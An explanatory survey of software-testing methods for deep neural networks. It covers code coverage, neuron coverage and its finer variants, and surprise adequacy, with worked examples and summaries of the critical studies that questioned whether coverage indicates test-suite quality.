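# Software testing methods for deep neural networks, and what their critics found

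## What software testing offered, and why neural networks needed something new

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers have refined it over several decades, mostly on programs whose rules people wrote line by line. For a deep neural network, a training procedure derives the rules from examples. Such networks now help to steer cars, read medical scans and screen files for malware. From 2017 onwards, software engineers tried to test these networks with their existing techniques. One group of these techniques, which measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, drew serious criticism within a few years.

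### Testing an ordinary program

A test suite is a set of inputs that engineers use to check a program. They also need a test oracle to determine whether the output for each input is right. The oracle can be a specification, an older version of the program, or a person who looks at the result.

Suppose a function sets ticket prices for a museum that charges 5 for children aged 12 or under and 10 for everyone else. The programmer has written "if the age is less than 12, set the price to 5", so the function is wrong only for twelve-year-olds. The mistaken comparison is the fault, and a twelve-year-old being charged 10 is its visible effect.

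Engineers cannot count the faults they have missed, so they often measure what the test suite exercises instead. A coverage criterion specifies what a suite should exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's executable statements that run at least once. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of branches that the suite takes. If the suite for the ticket function contains only a five-year-old, every statement runs and statement coverage is 100%, but the condition is never false, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a forty-year-old raises branch coverage to 100% as well, yet neither test reveals the fault. Although low coverage shows that part of a program is untested, full coverage does not show that the program is free of faults.

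### When nobody knows the right answer

In the museum ticket example, the oracle is a price list. Many programs have no such oracle, because people wrote them to find answers they did not have. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described this difficulty in 1982, and much of the later work on testing is an attempt to get around it.

Differential testing is one way to find bugs without working out the right result beforehand. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) reports on several years of testing compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, at Digital Equipment Corporation. McKeeman's team generated C programs automatically and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, the team had found a possible bug. The method uses computer time to save human effort. It also raises false alarms, because the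 C standard leaves some constructs open and two correct compilers can therefore disagree. To filter these out, McKeeman regenerated each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded it if it had broken the rules of the language.

The quality of the generated inputs mattered a great deal. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words, so the team worked up through seven levels of input, ending with programs that resembled real ones. Even then, developers sometimes dismissed the bug reports, typically replying, "Nobody would do that." They had some reason to object, because a development team can fix only so many bugs and would rather fix those that customers encounter.

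Metamorphic testing needs only one program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, constructed new tests from the ones a program had passed, which testers usually set aside as uninformative. The tester needs a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a program that computes the sine of an angle in degrees might return 0.8415 for 57.3. A tester without a table of sines would find it hard to check that answer. But sin *x* equals sin(180 − *x*), so the program should return the same value for 122.7. If it returns 0.8402, at least one of the two answers is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test would also miss an error that affected both answers equally.

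Fuzzing grew out of an accident that Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) describe in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*. One of them was working from home over a dial-up line on a stormy night, and the rain put stray characters into his commands. They were surprised that this noise could crash programs. The three then fed random characters to UNIX utilities on purpose and crashed between 25% and 33% of them on every version of the system they tried. Testers need no further oracle to recognise a crash as a failure, because a crash is never the right result. Later fuzzers alter existing inputs, called seed inputs, and keep the altered ones that trigger new behaviour, typically by reaching code that no earlier input had reached. Coverage, which had been used to grade finished test suites, now also guided the search for new tests.

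### What a neural network computes

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns them into other numbers, such as a score for "car" and a score for "face". Between the two sit layers of small computing units, the neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function φ to the sum:

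*a* = φ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation for that input, which the neuron passes to the next layer. A common choice of φ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give an activation of 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.5, the sum drops to −0.4, so the activation is zero and the neuron has no influence on the layers after it.

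Training sets a neural network's weights by running the network on labelled examples, computing a loss that grows with the distance between the outputs and the labels, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that loss. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. After many rounds, the network fits the examples and usually also does well on similar new inputs. Nobody can work out the rules it has learned by reading its weights, which may number in the millions.

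If the weights are held fixed and the input varies instead, the same calculus gives a gradient that shows the effect of each pixel on the output. In the neuron above, as long as the sum stays positive, raising the first input by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change an input step by step to move the output towards one they choose.

Adversarial examples are the best-known product of this trick. An attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and changes many pixels by a tiny amount, each in the direction that makes the network's answer worse. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network now gives it a different label. By 2017 researchers had shown that image classifiers with excellent scores on randomly chosen test images fail in this way, so a good average score does not rule out errors on inputs nearly identical to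 ones the network classifies correctly.

### Two gaps

The usual way to test a network is to split labelled data at random, train on one part and measure the share of correct answers on the other. The labels serve as the oracle, and people have to supply them. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018), a survey of testing practice, describes manual labelling as very expensive, slow and prone to error. Sometimes it is hard even for specialists. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a security professional, who will struggle to tell whether a file is malicious without running it, and running every file in a sealed environment takes time.

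Another problem, besides cost, is that a random sample of the available data contains few rare cases. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier for cars and faces that makes mistakes when an image contains both a nose and a lot of red. Ordinary test photographs would rarely contain both, so the error would stay hidden until the classifier received an unusual image, such as a photograph of a clown.

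Adversarial examples don't require people to label new images. The altered image can keep the original's label because the alteration is too small to matter to a person. After a larger alteration, somebody has to look at the image again and decide what it shows. The method therefore finds many mispredictions, which are wrong outputs on single inputs, but only very close to images that people have already labelled.

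The second gap concerns coverage. An engineer could try to judge how thoroughly a suite exercises a network by measuring the statement coverage of the code that runs it. When Pei and colleagues did this, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code for most of the systems they tested. The ticket function sends different ages down different branches, but a typical image classifier performs the same chain of multiplications and additions on every image, and only the numbers change. Statement coverage therefore reaches its maximum at the first test and cannot distinguish a suite of one image from a suite of a million. The same single inputs pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above a chosen threshold. This contrast motivated neuron coverage, which counts the neurons pushed above the threshold instead of the statements run.

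Software testers were already working on machine learning around 2010, when groups led by Christian Murphy and Xiaoyuan Xie applied metamorphic testing to learning programs. One relation they used was that many algorithms should produce the same classifier when the training examples are reordered. They mainly tested the code that does the learning. Ben Braiek and Khomh explain that this code is hard to check because no oracle exists for the parameters that training produces, so a programming mistake can easily look like a mediocre model. But even flawless learning code can produce a network that mistakes clowns for cars if the training data contained no clowns. The work that began in 2017 tested the finished network.

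Research on testing deep neural networks grew quickly. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 89 papers on coverage-based testing alone, the earliest from 2017. They write that this approach assumes a test suite is more likely to uncover errors if it explores more of a network's behaviour, as measured by coverage. The assumption seemed plausible largely because testers had made a similar one about ordinary software, but there it was already in some doubt.

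### Code coverage under suspicion

Larger test suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage itself contributes nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of size. They took the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines of code, and drew 31,000 random suites from them, 1,000 at each of several fixed sizes for each program. Instead of real faults, they used mutants, which are copies of a program in which a tool has inserted one small defect, such as a reversed condition or a missing call. A suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

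When suite size was ignored, test suites with higher coverage also tended to detect a larger share of mutants. Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), was between 0.79 and 0.95 across the five programs. Among suites of equal size, the agreement was always weaker, typically low or moderate. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell to practically zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

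More demanding criteria did not help. Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured modified condition coverage, which needs 2ⁿ tests for a decision with *n* conditions and resembles the criterion that American aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. It ranked the test suites almost exactly as statement coverage did. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding undertested parts of a program but unsuitable as a target.

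The study has weak points, some of them acknowledged in the paper. It tested suites on mutants rather than real faults. It also counted any mutant that the developers' full suite missed as harmless, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants. The random suites rarely reached very high coverage. At the same conference, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reported the opposite result, a strong correlation between statement coverage and mutant detection across 250 Java projects.

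Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes were co-authors of a paper meant to settle the matter. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) object to drawing random suites of a fixed size, because developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests. Size and coverage are also so closely linked that fixing one removes most of the variation in the other, which necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection.

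They also identify a statistical problem with studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault. In one of their examples, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool reveal the fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool detects it 91% of the time, and when nearly every suite succeeds, the correlation between the criterion and detection cannot exceed about 0.56, however good the criterion is. This problem is less serious for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants and correlated rankings, than for later work on single faults.

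Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from Java programs. They built suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it covered something new, and compared each suite with a random one of the same size. The suites chosen for coverage detected the faults more often, at every size up to the point where nothing remained to cover. This is decent evidence that coverage helps in choosing the next test, but it still does not show that a high coverage percentage means a suite is good. The experiment also measured coverage of statements and branches, where a programmer can have made a mistake, and it is not obvious that the same is true of a neuron whose activation passes a threshold.

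## Neuron coverage and its finer variants

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the test suite and *t* the threshold, then

NC(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate neuron coverage for a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. For their input, four of the six neurons have values above 0, so coverage at threshold 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one neuron exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%.

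The formula that Pei and colleagues printed when they introduced neuron coverage in 2017 mistakenly counts only the neurons that exceed the threshold for *all* inputs in *T*, whereas their text counts a neuron as soon as one input activates it. Harel-Canada and colleagues repeat the printed version. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the correct condition, that at least one test activates the neuron. Suppose a second input activates only the two neurons that the first one missed at threshold 0. Together the two inputs cover all six neurons. Under the printed formula they cover none, because no neuron is active for both, and adding tests could never raise coverage. Pei and colleagues' own results rise with the number of tests, so their software evidently follows the text.

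A single threshold makes little sense if one layer produces values around 0.1 and another values around 10. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs of such layers, so that for each input the smallest output in the layer becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

scaled output = (out − min) / (max − min)

Scaling a layer's outputs to the range 0 to 1 turns 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 into 0, 0.5 and 1, and does the same to 2, 6 and 10. The scaled value measures a neuron's output relative to the others in its layer, and no longer how strongly the neuron responds. Unless all outputs in a layer are equal, the strongest neuron always passes a threshold of 0.75, even for an image to which the whole layer barely responds, and the weakest always gets 0.

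Researchers have mostly used thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, and the choice can greatly change the measured coverage. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured coverage for ResNet20, an image classifier, on its standard test set and found 100% at thresholds 0 and 0.2, 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

Even the number of neurons in a network depends on how one counts them. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 in DAVE-2, Nvidia's network for steering a car, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669. The most likely reason is that such networks apply each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions in an image, and one can count the filter once or count every position separately.

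### Is a neuron like a statement?

Pei and colleagues justify neuron coverage by comparing neurons to program statements. Each transforms the outputs of earlier ones and passes on the result. Networks have no explicit branches, but a neuron that outputs zero has no influence on the neurons after it, much like a statement that did not run.

Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to statement coverage, because a program may skip some statements but a network computes every neuron for every input. Usman and colleagues point out that activating a neuron once may therefore reveal very little. The argument that an inactive neuron has no influence also fails at higher thresholds, because a neuron with a scaled output of 0.7 counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.75 yet can still affect every neuron it feeds. Finally, a test suite that never runs the mistaken comparison in the museum's ticket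 function cannot reveal the mistake, but nobody has shown that a network's mistakes are similarly located in individual neurons.

The argument also depends on the assumption that each neuron detects its own feature, such as a nose or the colour red. Pei and colleagues cite research on what neurons respond to, though they concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. As further evidence, they ran LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, on 100 pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits. Each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Images of the same digit shared an average of 74.2 active neurons, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits.

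This is good evidence that the set of active neurons depends on the digit, but much weaker evidence that each neuron represents one feature. If every neuron were equally likely to be active, independently of the others, two images would share only about 26 active neurons, so many neurons apparently respond to most digits. Because images of the same digit overlap so heavily, once a suite contains a few eights, further eights activate hardly any new neurons, even if the network misclassifies some of them. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, plotted the activations of three digit networks for 100 images of each digit and found the same grouping by class. They conclude that blindly trying to raise neuron coverage is unreasonable, since an input's class largely determines which neurons it activates.

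Pei and colleagues' own clown example shows a problem with the last step in the argument, that a suite which activates more neurons exercises more of the rules the network has learned. The imagined classifier fails when its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron are active together. An ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second, so a suite of these two photographs covers both neurons without testing the combination.

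Pei and colleagues found that their tool, DeepXplore, produced more varied images when it was set to increase coverage as well as find errors. In three runs with 2,000 digit images each, coverage rose by only one or two percentage points, but the average distance between the altered images and the originals grew by 7% to 30%. The number of errors found fell by about a tenth, which they attribute to the search focusing less on repeats of the same error. However, they measured distance by adding up the changes in pixel brightness, and an image can change a lot by that measure without engaging a different rule in the network.

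### Full coverage from a handful of images

DeepXplore alters existing images to activate more neurons while looking for disagreements between networks. Starting from nine images of digits, it reached 100% neuron coverage on each of three networks in about seven seconds. For networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, it needed 35 images and about 45 seconds. These figures exclude fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Pei and colleagues left them out because some of their neurons are very hard to activate.

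Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's code on LeNet-1, the smallest of the digit networks, and reached 100% neuron coverage at threshold 0 with two inputs. Most inputs activated all the neurons. They continued to find errors after reaching full coverage. They also report, from experiments by Youcheng Sun and colleagues, that 25 random inputs are enough for nearly 100% coverage.

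Neuron coverage can reach its maximum after only a few tests, so it cannot distinguish a small suite from a thorough one. When Usman and colleagues gradually added test images to a suite for LeNet-5, coverage reached its maximum after a tenth of the images. In another experiment, they gave a digit-recognition network 800 images of the same digit, and coverage was 100% at threshold 0.

Coverage rises more slowly when the activation threshold is higher. At a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 images in the standard digit test set together activated only 57.7% of the neurons in Pei and colleagues' LeNet-1. It's unclear whether the remaining neurons represent untested behaviour or whether no realistic digit could activate them that strongly.

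### Ranges instead of a threshold

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron, from its lowest to its highest output across all training inputs. Values within this range form the neuron's major function region, and values outside it are called corner cases.

*k*-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of each neuron's outputs in training into *k* equal sections and measures the share of sections, over all neurons, that the test suite reaches. Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 in training, and *k* is 4. Tests with outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 reach only the first and last sections, so coverage of this neuron is 50%. Under neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, the first test alone would have covered this neuron.

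Ma and colleagues set *k* to 1,000 or 10,000. Because an input reaches at most one section per neuron, a suite of 100 images can cover at most 10% of the sections at *k* = 1,000. Coverage therefore depends on the size of the suite, which was already a problem in the studies of code coverage.

Neuron boundary coverage measures the share of neurons' corners that the suite reaches. Each neuron has two corners, one above its highest training value and one below its lowest. If the example neuron above outputs 2.3, it reaches its upper corner, so coverage is 1/2. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only upper corners, so the same output gives 1/1. If a ReLU neuron output 0 for any training image, no input can reach its lower corner, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Full boundary coverage is therefore impossible for many networks.

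Corner coverage also depends heavily on where the boundaries lie. On LeNet-4, another of the digit networks, the standard test set reached 9.1% of the corners. When Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by half a standard deviation of the neuron's output, coverage fell to 0.7%.

Top-*k* neuron coverage compares neurons within a layer and measures the share that ranked among the *k* most active for at least one input. For example, if *k* is 2 and a layer's four neurons output 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the second and fourth are in the top two. If another input gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first and second are. Three of the four neurons have now been in the top two, so coverage is 75%. This criterion needs no training data. Usman and colleagues found that on LeNet-5 it also stopped rising after a tenth of the test set.

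Ma and colleagues also count top-*k* patterns, the distinct combinations of top neurons across all layers. The two inputs above produce two patterns. On large networks, almost every image produces its own pattern. Even with *k* = 1, 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns on both networks they tried.

To test whether the criteria respond to errors, Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to the ordinary test images. Coverage rose in most cases. One attack raised strong activation coverage on LeNet-4 from 13.5% to 27.7%, while another, by Carlini and Wagner, left it at 13.5%. But the added examples doubled the size of the test suites, and the study did not compare them with suites enlarged by the same number of ordinary images.

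Usman and colleagues ran a fairer test by keeping the suite at 1,000 images and replacing up to 10% of them with adversarial ones. Coverage still rose under the multisection, boundary and strong activation criteria, while neuron coverage stayed flat at three of its four thresholds. The finer criteria therefore detect something that neuron coverage misses, at least for adversarial inputs.

### A criterion from avionics

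None of these measures looks at how one neuron affects another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed the criterion from aviation rules that does something similar for programs, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "(*a* > 3 or *b* = 0) and *c* ≠ 4", four tests are enough:

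| Test | *a* > 3 | *b* = 0 | *c* ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes.

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron is "on" if its weighted sum is zero or more and "off" otherwise. Under sign-sign coverage, a test suite covers a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if it contains two inputs between which the first neuron switches, all others in that neuron's layer stay on or off as before, and the second neuron switches too. The coverage figure is the share of such pairs that the suite covers.

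Three further criteria allow for the fact that neurons can change a lot without switching. The tester has to specify how large a change in value counts. Sun and colleagues illustrate all four on a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons:

| Criterion | Change in the earlier layer | Change in the later neuron | Later neuron's sum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | one neuron switches | switches | 0.8 → −14 |
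| Value-sign | values change, no neuron switches | switches | 8 → −0.5 |
| Sign-value | one neuron switches | large change, no switch | 12 → 2.1 |
| Value-value | values change, no neuron switches | large change, no switch | 8 → 2.7 |

Sign-sign coverage is supposed to show that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one, but the example in the first row does not. The later neuron computes 2*a* − 7*b* + *c* from the activations *a*, *b* and *c* of the earlier layer. These are 0.4, 0 and 0 for the first input, which gives 0.8, and 0, 2 and 0 for the second, which gives −14. A sum of exactly 0 counts as on, so the second neuron was on for both inputs and only the first switched. The criterion therefore attributes the change to *a*, but the drop comes from *b*, which rose from 0 to 2. If only *a* had fallen to 0, the later neuron's sum would have been 0 and it would have stayed on.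 Holding the other neurons' signs fixed still lets their values change, so it does not isolate the effect of one neuron the way holding the other conditions fixed isolates the effect of one condition in a program.

Sign-sign coverage is nevertheless much harder to achieve than neuron coverage. Sun and colleagues prove that a test suite can achieve it only if every hidden neuron has been on at least once, because a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs. The number of requirements also grows quickly. Two layers of 100 neurons each contain only 200 neurons, but these form 10,000 pairs across the layers.

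Two ordinary images rarely differ in the sign of only one neuron, so testers have to construct inputs that do. For small networks, Sun and colleagues take an existing input and keep part of its pattern of on and off neurons fixed. This makes the corresponding part of the network linear, so a linear programming solver can find the closest input that meets the requirement, if one exists. On ten small digit-recognition networks, this method achieved 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples.

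The solver is too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so Sun and colleagues use a gradient search for these, which may fail to find inputs that exist. They also group neurons into larger features, as Usman and colleagues do in their comparison. Even with grouping, the standard test set achieved only 10.6% sign-sign coverage on LeNet-5.

### Combinations and paths

Most failures in ordinary software depend on the interaction of only a few parameters, so combinatorial testing tries all combinations of values for any *t* parameters instead of for all of them at once. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) applies this idea to the neurons in a layer with a set of criteria called DeepCT. Since a neuron can output infinitely many values, DeepCT only records whether each neuron is active.

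With *t* = 2, a layer of three neurons has three pairs, each with four possible states (both active, only the first, only the second, neither), for a total of 12. One input that activates all three neurons brings neuron coverage to 100% but reaches only 3 of the 12 states, so DeepCT's dense coverage is 25%. Its sparse coverage, the share of pairs for which the suite has reached all four states, is 0%. Three more inputs that put the first two neurons in their other three states while the third stays active raise dense coverage to 8/12 and sparse coverage to 1/3.

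If each neuron is either active or inactive, a layer of 100 neurons has 19,800 possible combinations of states for pairs of neurons and almost 1.3 million for triples. Ben Braiek and Khomh doubted in 2018 that testing these combinations had been shown to work on large, complex networks. Testing one layer at a time also misses combinations of neurons in two different layers.

Sekhon and Fleming tried to combine the ideas behind MC/DC and DeepCT. Their criterion considers every triplet made up of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, and requires each pair within a triplet to show all four combinations of active and inactive. LeNet-5 alone has 651,720 triplets. Ten random images reached 8.9% coverage on average across three digit-recognition networks, and 550 images generated to increase coverage reached 31%. The same kind of search raised neuron coverage to 98.5%.

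They also compare the 8.9% with a neuron coverage of 30.5% for ten random images, supposedly at threshold 0. The comparison is doubtful because 30.5% is exactly the average of the figures Pei and colleagues published for the same three architectures at threshold 0.75. A low percentage is also hard to interpret. LeNet-1 stayed at about 11.6% because its neurons are nearly always active together, and nobody knows how many of the missing states any input could produce.

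Path-based criteria measure coverage across several layers. In DeepPath, a group of criteria from 2019 that Guo and colleagues describe, a path is a sequence of connected neurons, one per layer. The most detailed version requires tests to produce every sequence of active and inactive states along each path. Three layers of ten neurons contain 1,000 paths with eight possible sequences each, or 8,000 requirements. With 100 neurons per layer, there are 8 million. Any single input meets exactly one requirement per path, so the first test already achieves 12.5% coverage.

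Most of these paths probably matter little to any particular decision. *NPC* (2022), which responds to earlier criticism of coverage criteria, therefore keeps only the neurons that contribute most. It works backwards from the network's output, assigning each neuron a share of the responsibility. The most responsible neurons in each layer form a critical decision path, and the training data supply the paths to cover. If the data yield 20 distinct paths and the test suite follows five, structure-based path coverage is 25%. An activation-based version also measures how much of the range of values along each path the suite has explored.

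The result is easier to interpret than a count of active neurons, but it depends on the backward technique identifying the right neurons. The method also requires the weights, the training data and parameters that need tuning. According to Guo and colleagues, it does not carry over directly to networks that output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a class.

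## Measures based on distance from the training data

Boundary coverage counts a neuron that barely exceeds its highest training value the same as one that exceeds it tenfold. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected that such counts give little information about any individual input. They proposed measuring how far each input's activations are from those of the training data. In their view, a network is more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test suite should range from inputs that resemble the training data to inputs that differ greatly from it.

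### Surprise adequacy

The activation trace of an input is the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, often a single layer. Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a new input's trace is compared with those of the training inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo defined two versions.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works only for classifiers. For a new input *x*, let *a* be the training input with the closest trace among those that the network assigns to the same class as *x*. Let *b* be the training input whose trace is closest to that of *a* among those in all other classes. Then

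DSA(*x*) = dist(*x*, *a*) / dist(*a*, *b*)

where dist is the ordinary straight-line distance between two traces. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network classifies a new image with the trace (4, 0) as a 3. The closest training image of a 3 has the trace (1, 0), and the closest trace to that one from any other digit is (5, 3). The two distances are 3 and 5, so the DSA is 0.6. A new image with the trace (1, 1) would have a DSA of only 0.2. Dividing by the second distance puts the first in proportion, since a distance of 3 means much more if another class is 5 away than if it is 100 away.

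Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) also works for networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. It estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. The technique, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve *K* on each training trace and averages the heights of all these curves at the new trace:

*f*(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) · Σ *K*(trace(*x*) − trace(*t*)), summed over all *t* in *T*

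LSA(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*)

Here *T* is the training set or, for a classifier, the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as *x*. The minus sign makes rare traces score higher. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. Neither version needs a label for the new input, because both use the class that the network predicts.

To measure surprise coverage, the tester chooses an upper bound *U* and divides the range from 0 to *U* into *n* equal buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain the surprise value of at least one test input. With *U* = 2 and *n* = 4, the two images above fall into the first and second buckets, so coverage is 50%. An image with a DSA of 3 would add nothing because it is above the bound. Kim, Feldt and Yoo need the bound because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, such as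 a photograph of a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 buckets and set the upper bounds by hand. For LSA, the bounds ranged from 5 for one steering network to 2,000 for a digit classifier. Coverage depends directly on the bound, so doubling *U* while keeping the buckets the same width halves coverage unless some test inputs exceed the old bound. Coverage also depends on the size of the test suite, as with *k*-multisection coverage, because each input fills at most one bucket.

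### What surprise detects

Kim, Feldt and Yoo first checked whether networks were less accurate on surprising images. They sorted the test images by surprise in two datasets, the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was lower on sets that included more surprising images.

They then used surprise to tell adversarial examples from ordinary test images. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example ranks as more surprising than a randomly chosen ordinary image, so guessing gives 50%. With traces from all neurons, DSA reached 97% to 99% on digits, depending on the attack, and 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10. The choice of layer can make a large difference. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on the digit network, LSA scored over 99% in three layers but 38% in the last hidden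 layer, where the adversarial examples tended to be less surprising than the ordinary images.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated the digit experiment on 100 separately trained networks with the same architecture. The average AUC for adversarial examples was 97% with DSA and 92% with LSA. For more realistic changes, such as altered contrast, it fell to 84% and 78%. On one kind of adversarial example, the AUC with LSA ranged from 88% to 96% across the networks, which differed only because of chance events in training. The scores show that surprise can separate altered images from unaltered ones. Weiss and colleagues point out that they do not depend on whether the network classified an image correctly, so they do not show how well surprise separates wrong answers from right ones.

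The evidence for surprise *coverage* is weaker. When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added five batches of 1,000 adversarial digits to the 10,000 ordinary ones, DSA-based coverage rose from 46% to 72%, while neuron coverage rose only from 43% to 45%. Like Ma and colleagues in their experiment with DeepGauge, they did not control for the growth of the test suite.

They also retrained networks on 100 altered images drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The widest range gave the best results in 13 of 23 settings. In the most striking case, accuracy on one kind of adversarial digit was 15.6% after retraining on the least surprising quarter of the DSA range and 27.7% after retraining on the full range, which is the 77.5% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract. With LSA, for the same attack, accuracy was slightly lower after retraining on the full range (23.7%) than on the lowest quarter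 (25.8%). A wider range seems to help fairly often, but not reliably.

DSA was also slow to compute, because it compares every test input with every training input. The original program took almost five minutes for 10,000 digit images on a laptop. Weiss and colleagues reduced this to 13 seconds, and found that using only a third of the training data hardly weakened the detection of adversarial examples. A later version of surprise adequacy uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activations vary and how they vary together. *MetaSel* (2025) still includes all three versions in its experiments on selecting test inputs.

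A more basic weakness is that surprise reduces an input to one number. A badly smudged 3 and an oddly slanted 8 may land in the same bucket, and the second then adds no coverage even though it tests something different. A related problem is that noise can raise coverage by making images less like the training data, without giving the test suite new subjects. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, made 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. On one network, the copies filled 307 DSA buckets beyond those the training data had filled, whereas the 10,000 original photographs filled only 146.

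### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues presented Neural Coverage (NLC), which works differently from neuron coverage, at a software engineering conference in 2023. NLC measures how the activations of a whole layer spread out over a test suite, and which neurons' activations rise and fall together.

Yuan and colleagues derived NLC from eight design requirements. Four concern what a measure should capture: the exact, continuous output of each neuron, the correlations between neurons, the shape of the distribution that a layer's outputs form, and the density of that distribution, which is low for unusual inputs. The other four are practical. A measure should have no settings for the tester to choose, and it should be able to use information from the training data, run as matrix operations on graphics processors, and take in new inputs without reprocessing the old ones. By their own assessment,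 NLC is the only measure that meets all eight.

For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For a pair of neurons, it uses the covariance:

cov(*i*, *j*) = average of (*oᵢ* − mean of *oᵢ*) · (*oⱼ* − mean of *oⱼ*) over the test suite

The covariance is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A layer of *m* neurons has an *m* × *m* covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. NLC averages the absolute values of all the entries, then adds up the results for all layers:

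NLC = Σ over layers of (1/*m*²) · Σ |cov(*i*, *j*)|, summed over all *i* and *j*

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a suite of two inputs produces the activations (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the four entries of the covariance matrix sum to 4, and NLC is 4/4 = 1.

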